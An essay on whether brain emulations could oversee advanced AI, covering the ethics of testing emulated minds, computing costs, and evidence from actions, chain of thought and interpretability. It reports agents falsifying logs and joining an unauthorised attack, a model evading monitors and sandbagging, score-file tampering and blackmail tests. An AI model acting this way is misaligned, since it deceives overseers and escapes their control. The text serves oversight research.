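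Competition makes it dangerous to wait for trustworthy emulations, but it also discourages careful supervision of untrustworthy ones. A company could use productive but untrusted emulations to develop better ones, or sell their labour, and careful supervision would delay those gains. Shulman's plan therefore needs a developer that checks everything its emulations do, even though it is in too much of a hurry to wait for trustworthy ones.

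### The case of Emma

The plan also requires people to make damaged minds and put them to work. The philosophers Bradley and Saad argue that making an advanced AI safe could easily involve seriously wronging it if it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right. Their main example is an emulation named Emma.

In the story, set in 2080, a non-profit builds Emma from averages of thousands of volunteers' brain scans, so she is not a copy of any particular person. At first she is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind works rather like a human mind in a dream or a psychosis. Another million years or so of trial and error make her rational.

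Then the engineers test her in virtual situations that set her wishes against humanity's interests, often deceiving her into believing she has escaped into the real world. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They roll her back to her most productive states, and find that she does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. They attach fear and anxiety to unwanted thoughts until she stops having those thoughts. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to find out whether her values hold. By the time of her general release, her copies have lived through about ten billion subjective years of tests.

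Bradley and Saad use Emma's case to set out ten ethical challenges, though they don't claim that a typical emulation would suffer everything she does. A developer would have to avoid or justify each challenge, and most apply directly to the tools that would make an overseer safe.

- **Copying.** The company creates each copy for its own purposes, and can foresee that the tests will harm her for somebody else's benefit.
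- **Testing.** Realistic tests need deception on a huge scale, as well as constant surveillance of her thoughts. They also need suffering, because the company wants to know how she behaves when she is desperate or bereaved.
- **Resetting and editing.** If Emma comes to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, the engineers delete the belief. Bradley and Saad regard this as brainwashing.
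- **Confining.** An emulation who has done nothing wrong is in the position of an innocent prisoner, and more freedom inside the prison doesn't make her imprisonment right. The engineers also stunt her by limiting abilities that she might have wanted to develop.
- **Deleting.** Destroying a person normally wrongs her very seriously. The company can't easily plead self-defence, since many of the copies it destroys are too confused to threaten anyone, and it created whatever danger the others pose.

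A faithful copy of the engineer would start with a working mind, so she would not go through Emma's millions of years of confusion. But the company would probably make many poor copies before a good one, and Shulman's untrusted emulations could have lives much like Emma's. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations as one of the field's ethical problems.

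Better evidence would also mean more harm. If each of the 3,000 test runs lasted a week for the engineer, they would add up to more than 57 years of staged crises, none of which the working copy would remember. Reaching a limit of one in a million would take more than 57,000 years. Gentler tests would reduce the suffering, but they would reveal less about how she behaves under the pressures most likely to break her.

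### Replies to the objection

One reply is that deletion is less terrible for an emulation than death is for us. Shulman's 2010 paper raises the view that deleting a copy and replacing her with one saved the night before is no worse than waking after a party with no memory of it. A 2009 survey cited in the paper asked philosophers whether a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, and slightly more thought she survives than thought she dies. The reply is plausible for a copy who has run for an hour, but much less so for one who has run for ten years and made friends. It also doesn't address suffering, since people feel pain whether or not they remember it later. Anders Sandberg, who works on the ethics of emulation, has discussed whether an emulation might volunteer for painful or lethal experiments because a backup would replace her.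 Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes that current views on self-experimentation would forbid this.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't make up for the harm by giving her a great deal of pleasure. They cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Compensation also doesn't carry over from one life to another, so a happy retirement for the copy who passes the tests does nothing for the copies the company deleted along the way.

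A stronger reply is that the alternatives are worse, and that some deception and confinement might be justified if emulated overseers could prevent a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad don't rule this out in principle, but they observe that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders as necessary for their own group. They are especially doubtful about the excuse that a less scrupulous rival will otherwise get there first. If every developer acts on that excuse, together they create the race that each of them cites as a reason. Shulman's 2012 argument relies on the same kind of race, so it has some of the same problem.

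An easier solution may be to emulate a real person, such as an engineer, who could read about the tests, resets and deletions and sign a consent form before the scan. Whether her signature binds the copy depends partly on what a copy is. If the emulation is a new person, the engineer has signed away somebody else's freedom, as a mother would if she signed a labour contract for her unborn daughter. If the emulation is the engineer herself, alive in another form, the signature carries more weight. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, suggests that in this case people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure. On either view, the copy must be free to change her mind, since even people who consent for themselves may withdraw from medical research halfway through, and courts refuse to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery.

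The engineer's consent would still be good evidence that her copy would also consent if asked before the first test, because the copy would wake with the same values. Somebody should still ask the copy then, and she should have a real alternative if she refuses, such as a life at ordinary speed without the job.

Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give informed consent to a process that depends on deceiving her. This may be too pessimistic. Patients in drug trials agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, and the engineer could likewise agree beforehand to tests that she won't recognise. But her copy would remember agreeing, so the more fully the company informs the engineer, the more reason her copy has to suspect that any crisis is staged, and the less the copy's good conduct proves. The company could erase the copy's memory of signing, but then the copy would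 not know that she had agreed.

*Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, proposes that a committee consent on behalf of a mind that doesn't exist yet. The essay also says that whoever consents has a duty not to harm the new mind intentionally, which seems to rule out staged bereavements.

Pay would help, but it wouldn't make the arrangement fair by itself. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma has no ready access to her money and no chance to look for other work, and that people can pay prisoners and slaves while still exploiting them. Similarly, they argue that appointing a welfare officer to represent her may be necessary, but would still leave her with no say in the wider laws and institutions that govern her life.

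Chomanski thinks the underlying problem is vulnerability. Someone is extremely vulnerable when she needs something to flourish, can get it from only one source, and that source is free to withhold it. An emulation depends in this way on whoever runs her computer. Regulators might restrain the people in charge through licences, inspections and review boards, but regulators have selfish motives and blind spots too. Chomanski would rather give emulations alternatives. They could use their wages to pay competing agencies for protection, or choose which country to belong to, so that other people would have a financial interest in looking after them.

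This might work for an emulated accountant. But an overseer would know a great deal about a dangerous AI and how to get past its safeguards, and the company could hardly let her take that knowledge to a rival. Sandberg suggests giving emulations strict privacy and legal protection, or ownership of the hardware they run on, an idea Chomanski also discusses. But the company loses a way to detect disloyalty if nobody may look inside an overseer's mind, and the company may be unable to switch her off if she owns the hardware.

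Retirement is more promising. The company could store each copy at the end of her service, or let her live on at a speed it could afford. A hundred retired copies running at a hundredth of normal speed would need roughly as much computing power as one at full speed, but they would find it almost impossible to hold a conversation with anyone outside. For this reason, Sandberg has asked, in remarks reported by Gizmodo, whether emulations have a right to run in real time. Storage would cost even less, but Bradley and Saad ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying backups.

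### The same qualities earn trust and create duties

The company chose the engineer for her conscience, her pride in her work and her discomfort when colleagues cover things up. Her emulation would need some version of these traits to be trustworthy in the way she was. But a being who can be distressed by a cover-up can probably also be distressed by captivity, so the same traits are reasons both to trust the emulation and to think that people could wrong her.

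Engineers might try to avoid this by removing Emma's capacity to suffer. Bradley and Saad expect that disabling the parts of her brain responsible for pain would impair her ability to function. Cases of people whose judgement fails when brain damage disrupts their emotions support this view. A less humanlike overseer might be less likely to count as a moral patient, but people would find it harder to tell what harmed it and would lose the main reason for choosing an emulation.

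An emulation might behave exactly like the engineer and feel nothing, as some theories that tie consciousness to biology imply. The company could then have a trustworthy overseer whom nobody could harm, but it would have no way of being sure that the emulation felt nothing. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. On current evidence, they think it unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. Even at 1 per cent, ten billion subjective years of testing would carry the same expected moral weight as 100 million years that were certain to matter.

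They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until somebody resolves these problems. A company that went ahead anyway could reduce the harm by asking each copy for her agreement, keeping the tests short and mild, and retiring copies instead of deleting them. The company would then know less about how she behaves under extreme pressure, but she would have fewer reasons to turn against it. If an overseer learned that her employer had deceived her thousands of times and deleted most of her copies, perhaps because the AI she was watching truthfully told her, she would have a serious grievance against the people she was protecting.

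## How much more an emulation could follow by running faster and in many copies

An overseer who is loyal, well tested and decently treated still has to keep up with the AI she is watching. The power company's emulated engineer has the same mind as the woman the company copied, so she can follow more than that woman could only if the company runs her faster or in many copies.

### Speed, copies and better thinking

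An overseer could outdo a human one by thinking faster, by working alongside copies of herself, or by thinking better, so that she grasps ideas a human never would, however long she had. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only runs faster is no more intelligent than before. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, similarly distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a sped-up human-equivalent mind, from "strong superhumanity", which he thinks would be profoundly different but finds hard to describe.

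With enough fast hardware, an unmodified emulation can run faster and in many copies, but she can only become a better thinker the way anyone does, by studying. At a speed-up of 100, one copy of the engineer could spend a year on number theory in under four days, while another studied network protocols. But nobody knows how to merge two copies' memories, so the company would get a team of specialists rather than a single overseer who knew everything they knew.

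Speed and copies are not interchangeable either. Ten of the engineer's 200 hours of code review might have to be done in order, because each step depends on the one before. A hundred copies at ordinary speed could then share the other 190 hours and finish the job in just under 12. A thousand copies would need a little over ten hours, and adding more could not bring the time below ten. One emulation running at 100 times ordinary speed would finish in two hours, using at least as much computing power as the hundred copies.

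Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. The part of a job that can't be divided caps the gain from dividing the rest. The law also applies when one stage of a job speeds up and another doesn't. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is already the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

### Reading the work of 30,000 agents

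It is an open question whether people can keep overseeing AI research as AI systems take over more of it, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to help answer it. Figures published by Anthropic give an idea of how much there would be to read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform.

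The rest of this calculation uses assumed figures. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 37.5 words, together they would write about 97 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute without rest would read 360,000 words a day. Reading all of it would therefore take about 270,000 emulations at ordinary speed, or 2,700 running 100 times as fast.

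The assumed output of the agents is probably too high, because they spend part of their time waiting for programs to run. Other assumptions make the number of emulations too low. An emulation of a human brain would presumably still get tired, and if she could read for only eight hours in every 24 of her own time, the company would need three times as many emulations. The assumed reading speed also suits a novel better than a program. At the engineer's pace of 200 lines an hour, with ten words to a line, an emulation would read code at about 33 words a minute, and the company would need about two million emulations instead of 270,000.

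Reading a random 1 per cent of the output would take only 2,700 emulations at ordinary speed, or 27 running 100 times faster. If the agents showed some harmful behaviour in 300 transcripts, a 1 per cent sample would include at least one of those transcripts about 95 per cent of the time. But the sample would miss a single act of sabotage 99 per cent of the time, so random sampling is much better for learning how the agents generally behave than for stopping rare sabotage.

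The company could instead have its overseers review whatever already looks suspicious. Anthropic does something like this with software, according to Mint's report. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

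Emulations could fill some of the gap between 100,000 and 50. If a flagged transcript runs to 20,000 words (another assumption), 800 emulations at ordinary speed could read all of them, or eight running 100 times faster. They could also review actions before an AI takes them. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, notes that the first monitor usually takes seconds, and a five-second delay would give an overseer at that faster speed more than eight minutes to think about an action. But she would see only what the software had flagged, so she would never notice an AI that knew how to look ordinary to the filter.

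### What the emulations would cost to run

Estimates of energy use and monetary cost vary enormously. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warns that assuming a number of operations per second for a brain and calculating energy use from it "will give you any answer you want". Estimating a cost in money this way has the same problem.

Many published figures for the brain's computing power also measure something other than what an emulation would need. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts a central value of 10^16 operations a second, within a range from 10^15 to 10^17, but uses it only as a unit for comparing civilisations' computing and explicitly does not claim that this much would reproduce a human mind. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an investigation into how much computing power would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. A machine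 might do the engineer's job with far less computing power than it would take to copy how her neurons do it.

The most detailed estimates of the computing power needed for emulation are in a 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They depend on how much biological detail the model includes. A spiking network, which treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires, needs about 10^18 operations a second to run in real time. A model that divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks the electrical currents in them needs about 10^22, or about 10^25 if it also tracks the chemicals of the cells' metabolism.

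Newer figures agree fairly well with the lowest of these estimates. Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a digital neuron and its synapses require one to ten million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second.

A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as large as they come in 2026, can hold 500,000 processors if each needs two kilowatts, including cooling. If each processor performs at most 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the data centre performs at most 10^21. The last two columns of the table give the number of such data centres needed to run enough emulations to read the 30,000 agents' output. The number is the same for slow and fast emulations, on the favourable assumption that running an emulation 100 times faster takes only 100 times as much computing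 power.

| Model of the brain | Operations a second, in real time | Emulations per data centre | Data centres to read everything | Data centres to read 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons, low estimate | 10^17 | 10,000 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 1,000 | 270 | 2.7 |
| Electrical compartments | 10^22 | 0.1 | 2.7 million | 27,000 |
| Compartments and metabolism | 10^25 | 0.0001 | 2.7 billion | 27 million |

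If emulations can use the simplest models of neurons, having them check a 1 per cent sample of an AI system's work would be expensive but imaginable. If each neuron must be divided into electrical compartments, one of the largest data centres in the world could run only a single emulation, at a tenth of human speed.

Even the top two rows are probably too optimistic, because they count arithmetic and ignore the time processors spend moving data. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calls data movement the main computational bottleneck today. He estimates that a human-scale model would need 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) even if it represented each neuron in the simplest possible way, and that the GPUs would spend most of their time fetching and storing data. At 20,000 GPUs per emulation, the data centre could run 25 emulations, compared with a thousand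 or more in the table.

The closest thing to a test supports the same conclusion. Schons reports that in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, even though it was much simpler than a brain, with guessed wiring and between a tenth and a fifth of the usual number of synapses. It would have to run 12,000 times faster to reach 100 times real speed.

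Extra processors would not necessarily provide that speed, because they have to keep exchanging signals. The roadmap's electrical model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. At a speed-up of 100, each step would last a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. Signals between distant parts of the brain take several milliseconds, so processors at opposite ends of a building would have longer than one step to communicate, but neighbouring ones would have very little time. The roadmap expected early emulations to run close to real time for reasons of this kind. Michael Andregg of the computing company Fathom Radiant told Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop that estimates often overlook communication, although he expected the computing requirements to fall over the following five to ten years.

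The first overseers would probably be copies running at ordinary speed, if the company could afford them at all. Such copies are less useful than faster emulations when the work has to be done in order.

Simpler mathematical models of neurons could reduce the computation each emulation needs. The roadmap compares the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents a neuron's electrical currents in detail, with a simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich. The first takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while the second takes 13 and reproduces at least as many of the firing patterns on the roadmap's list. If the computation for the whole electrical model could be reduced by the same factor, the data centre could run about ten emulations in real time. But the simplified model leaves out the internal workings of the cell, and nobody knows whether those affect a person's judgement. The company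 might therefore have to choose between many overseers and a few it had better reason to trust.

### The overseer's bill and the AI's

The AI itself is much cheaper to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. That is about $22.50 an hour for each agent, presumably including the experiments they ran. At that rate, all 30,000 agents would cost $675,000 an hour.

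Now suppose that a GPU rents for $2 an hour. An emulation that occupies 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour, so the fleet's entire budget would pay for about 17 emulations. If they read at ordinary speed without rest, they would read one word in 16,000. Reading everything would cost 16,000 times as much as running the agents, and reading a 1 per cent sample would still cost 160 times as much.

Seventeen emulations could still be useful if the company gave them the right things to read. They could review about 2,100 of the flagged transcripts each week, compared with the roughly 50 that reach people now. But one emulation at ordinary speed costs $40,000 an hour, which would also hire 200 human engineers at $200 an hour, and they would review far more. At these prices, an emulation is worth having only for work the engineers can't do, such as reviewing an action in the seconds before it happens.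 That would take a large speed-up, which would raise the price at least another hundredfold.

Hardware will get cheaper, but so will running the monitored AI. At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell of Vast.ai argued that emulation is economically viable only if its total cost is no higher than that of AGI. That test is fair for emulations who compete with AI for ordinary jobs but too strict for overseers, since a bank doesn't expect its auditors to earn as much as its traders. Overseers must still fit within what a company will spend on safety. In a sample week in July 2026, according to Mint, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 per cent of the computing power that it used for AI research and development. Six per cent of the imaginary data centre is 30,000 GPUs, enough for one and a half of Schons's simplest emulations.

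### Reading is not understanding

This arithmetic measures oversight only by how much text gets read. Suppose the company could afford 100 copies and split the engineer's 40,000 lines of code among them, so that each read 400 lines. One copy sees a routine that opens a remote connection for maintenance, which is common. Another sees a routine that stops recording certain connections to save disk space, which also looks reasonable. Neither copy reports a problem, although the two routines together let the AI get in without leaving a record.

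The copies could share their findings, but a hundred sections make 4,950 pairs, and a plan that needs three routines could be spread across any of 161,700 combinations of three sections. Among 30,000 agents there are about 450 million pairs. Human organisations cope by having people write summaries for someone who looks at the whole, which works when the people writing them know which details matter. Here each copy would have to report a harmless-looking detail without knowing about the other detail that makes it matter. A single fast reader has a better chance of noticing the connection because she has read both routines herself, but she still has a human memory and may have read the first one a subjective month earlier.

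An overseer who thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for tests to run, and a test that takes an hour would take more than four days of her time. AI research is roughly analogous, because researchers also have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to do their sequential work about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress. It disputes an estimate from Anthropic that implies a figure nearer 40. Even the lower figure suggests that the overseer would not finish her investigations 100 times sooner.

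The engineer may never understand some things, however long she has. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. It probably would not, because the dog lacks the concepts and has no way to build them. If a more capable AI is as far beyond the engineer as she is beyond a dog, running 100 times faster would not help her understand it.

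The comparison with a dog is unfair to her in one respect, because people can write down what they learn and build on it. They went from Galileo to quantum computers in four hundred years with no noticeable improvement in their brains. An emulation running 100 times faster would live through four hundred years in four. But those centuries of progress involved millions of people who disagreed with one another, and experiments that faster thinking would not have shortened. A few thousand copies of one power engineer would lack both that variety of people and the laboratories.

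Much also depends on whether the missing idea can be taught. A Roman engineer could probably have learned calculus from a good teacher in a year or two, but he might not have invented it in a thousand years. An emulation could learn ideas of that kind if somebody explained them, but the obvious teacher is the AI she is supposed to be checking, which could deliberately leave things out. She may also meet work that nobody could explain to her, because it consists of thousands of considerations that an AI weighs at once and that no human could hold in mind together. A strong chess player with a month for every move would play much better but would still almost certainly lose to the best programs.

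### Horses and cars

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, doubts that emulation is a practical way to keep up with AI. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises his point, made at a workshop that year, that little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars. A breeder could have produced a faster horse, and an owner could have bought more of them, but engineers could redesign the car from scratch. Emulations have the same handicap, because their makers can improve the computer that runs an emulation but have to leave the design of its mind alone if they want it to remain the same person.

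As an argument about competition, this is hard to answer, and the costs above support it. The usual reply is that an overseer isn't competing. She has to check the AI's work, which is often easier than producing it, just as a speed camera can catch a car without moving. The camera works because speed is simple to measure and drivers can't easily hide it. Some of the problems the engineer looks for are also easy to detect. She can tell that a program opens a connection nobody asked for, even if she could never have written the rest of it. But to tell whether a new design for the whole grid contains a subtle weakness, she may need to understand the design nearly as well as the AI does.

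The reply therefore covers part of the job, and the company has some control over how much. It could refuse any change to the grid that she can't follow, or require the AI to work in steps small enough for her to follow. With either rule, the company would give up some of the benefit of a more capable AI. Rivals without such a rule would have better software, as long as nothing went wrong.

The other way to help the emulated engineer keep up is to modify her mind. Tallinn also wondered, in Wiley's summary, whether there might be highly capable emulations that are not quite human, because giving up part of their humanity brings some other advantage. One obvious change is a larger working memory, which extra speed and copies don't provide, and it might do no harm. But the engineer earned her record of good conduct with an ordinary memory, so the company would have to test her again after each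 such change.

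## How an emulation would find out what another AI is doing

To find out what the monitored AI is doing, the power company's emulated engineer would need evidence about it and the ability to interpret that evidence. Running faster and remembering more would not be enough, and being a computer program herself would not necessarily give her a natural gift for the task.

### Whether one digital mind understands another

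An emulation would not understand another program just because both run on the same processor, which can also run a payroll or a weather forecast. Similarly, people and octopuses both think with neurons, but that does not let people know what an octopus is planning.

The engineer would not even have insight into her own computation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens by noting that people can observe little of their own brain activity. While you read a sentence, your brain adjusts your posture, controls your breathing and turns lines and curves into words, but you mostly notice the words. A faithful emulation would have the same limit. If the engineer opened the files that describe her simulated neurons, she would find billions of numbers and be no better able to interpret them than a neuroscientist studying somebody else's brain.

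Today's language models seem to have a similar limitation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models can put only a small part of their internal activity into words. Developers also do not understand how their own AI systems work, which often surprises people outside the field, as Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares making a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions for its growth but don't choose the resulting structure.

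The monitored AI may also work quite differently from a brain. Many neuroscientists think that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through loops of back-and-forth connections. Gurnee and colleagues found something like this broadcast in Claude, but it happens in a single pass through the network, without the loops. They also found words such as "leverage" and "threat" in the model's internal states. The engineer would know what those words mean, but any other person would too, so being digital gives her no added advantage here.

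### What being software could add

The company can record every number inside the monitored AI as it works. Nobody can do that with a living brain, and Amodei notes that data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. Human engineers could study the same recordings, but the emulation might have an advantage in how she receives the data and how long she has to think about it.

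An emulation could not read the data as text fast enough to keep up with even one AI. Gurnee and colleagues report their results for 25 layers, or stages of processing, in the model. If the AI writes 50 tokens a second and software prints only the most prominent word in each layer for each token, the emulation would have to read 1,250 words a second. Reading at an ordinary pace but running at 100 times human speed, she would get through about 417.

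The company could instead give the engineer a new sense by feeding a compressed version of the recordings into her simulated ears or skin. Some blind people have learned to recognise objects from a device that turns a camera's images into patterns of touch, so adult brains can adapt to unfamiliar signals to some extent. To train her, the company would need examples with known answers, such as recordings from models that researchers had taught to sabotage code, mixed with recordings from normal ones. With enough practice, she might recognise sabotage without having to work it out.

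This is speculation. Developers could instead train ordinary software on the same examples, and it would cost far less to run than an emulated human brain. The engineer's new sense would be worth having only if she could combine it with her knowledge of power grids and of the job the AI was doing. She might also have to relearn it after each major update to the AI, and it might fail on kinds of deception that were missing from her training.

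Extra time to study a single decision is a more dependable benefit. Suppose the company saves the AI's state just before the AI opens a remote connection. The engineer could remove one message from the AI's instructions and run the AI again from that state. If it no longer opens the connection, the message was part of the cause. Human engineers could do this too, but an hour's delay would give the emulated engineer four days to decide which experiments were worth running.

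### Actions

The simplest evidence is a record of what the AI did, including the commands it ran, the files it changed and the connections it opened. From this, the engineer can work out what a change to the grid's software would do, whatever the AI claims. But she often can't tell why the AI made the change. The same lines of code may open a connection for maintenance or for keeping access after the job ends. A disloyal AI may also act exactly like a loyal one while it waits for a better opportunity.

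The record of an AI's actions can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack into software. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, the agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions.

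The falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests by agents trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. The power company could reduce this risk by keeping a second record on equipment that the AI can't reach, such as a separate device that logs all network traffic. The engineer could then look for actions that appear in one record but not the other.

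### Chain of thought

An AI's written reasoning can show what it knew or intended when its actions don't make this clear. The chains of thought of the agents that attacked Hugging Face show that many of them knew the attack was outside their task and had not just misunderstood their instructions. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered warning a human. It found between three and six, none of which tried to do so.

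An AI's written reasoning is reliable evidence only to the extent that it matches how the AI decides. In some experiments, researchers slip a hint about the answer into a question, and models often use the hint without mentioning it. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

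The next year's models supported that description. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability, the extent to which its chain of thought reveals its misbehaviour, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's safety documentation, quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports that it holds for most lengths of output. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. According to Forkast, it scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of this ability, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol.

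OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that has to reason at length would have to write down more of its reasoning.

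These tests show what Astra can do when told to hide, but OpenAI believes the model is less inclined to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading chains of thought, some of the difference could be due to worse detection.

A design change could make chains of thought even less useful. Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. The engineer's speed wouldn't help then, because she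 can't read reasoning that the AI never writes down.

Retraining the AI whenever she found a suspicious thought could also make the evidence less reliable, because the AI might learn to stop writing such thoughts while continuing to act on them. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and METR suggests this as one possible reason why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read theirs. The power company would therefore be wise to keep her findings out of the AI's training, despite the temptation to use them to correct its behaviour.

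### Internal states

The engineer's third source of evidence is the activity inside the network, which may show what an AI is thinking but hasn't written. Interpretability researchers have decoded only part of it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million "features", or patterns that stand for concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in 2024. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3 per cent of them.

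For each word in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues' method finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They calculate how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the activity at the final layer, and convert the result into scores for words. They average this effect over a thousand texts so that it reflects a general tendency to mention a concept rather than the peculiarities of one text. Applied to a running model, the method lists words that are represented in the model's internal activity but that it may never write.

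In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent on the list. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". So the patterns influence what the model reports, and don't just reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model.

A further test showed how small this reportable part is. The researchers recorded the model's internal pattern for a concept and split it into a combination of up to 16 of the word patterns and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the whole. When they swapped one concept for another using only the combination, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used only the remainder at the same strength.

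When the researchers suppressed the most active word patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but it lost almost all ability to reason in several steps. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but continued the passage in perfect Spanish when asked to do so. By analogy, an overseer could probably detect sabotage from the list of words if the AI had to think it through, but might miss sabotage that the AI carried out automatically.

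Anthropic has already used the method to look for misbehaviour. For one model, which researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the list included "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where the output looked normal. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared on the list as it wrote the false figures.

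The method can also show when good behaviour depends on circumstances. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged situation in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It didn't, but the method's list included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The power company would want a tool like this for its emulated engineer, who might also behave well because she suspects a test.

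Someone still has to interpret the list of words. If "hidden" appears while the AI edits the grid's software, it could refer to a concealed connection or to a hidden file, which is ordinary on a computer. The engineer's experience would help her judge which was more likely, and she could check by suppressing the pattern and rerunning the decision. In its basic form, the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network.

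The AI might also learn to control what appears on the list. When researchers asked Claude to think about citrus fruit while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. Larger models were generally better at this kind of task. An AI that knew about the method might try to fill its mind with innocent thoughts, although present models have only partial control. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the forbidden concept often appeared anyway.

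The engineer would learn most by comparing the three sources. Suppose the AI writes that it needs a connection for maintenance, but the word "secretly" appears in its internal states and the independent log shows the connection still open after the job is done. Each could have an innocent explanation, but it would be harder for an AI to falsify all three consistently than any one of them.

### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

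METR's investigation shows how hard it is to reconstruct what a large group of AI agents did, even with their reasoning available. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with the agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing. The agents doing the reading wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

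The investigators matched 93 of 100 randomly chosen agent messages to the exact actions that had sent them, which suggested that their data was nearly complete. They reconstructed how the attack developed and who coordinated it. The AI readers also classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer and 21 wanted to help their peers; some agents had more than one motive. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

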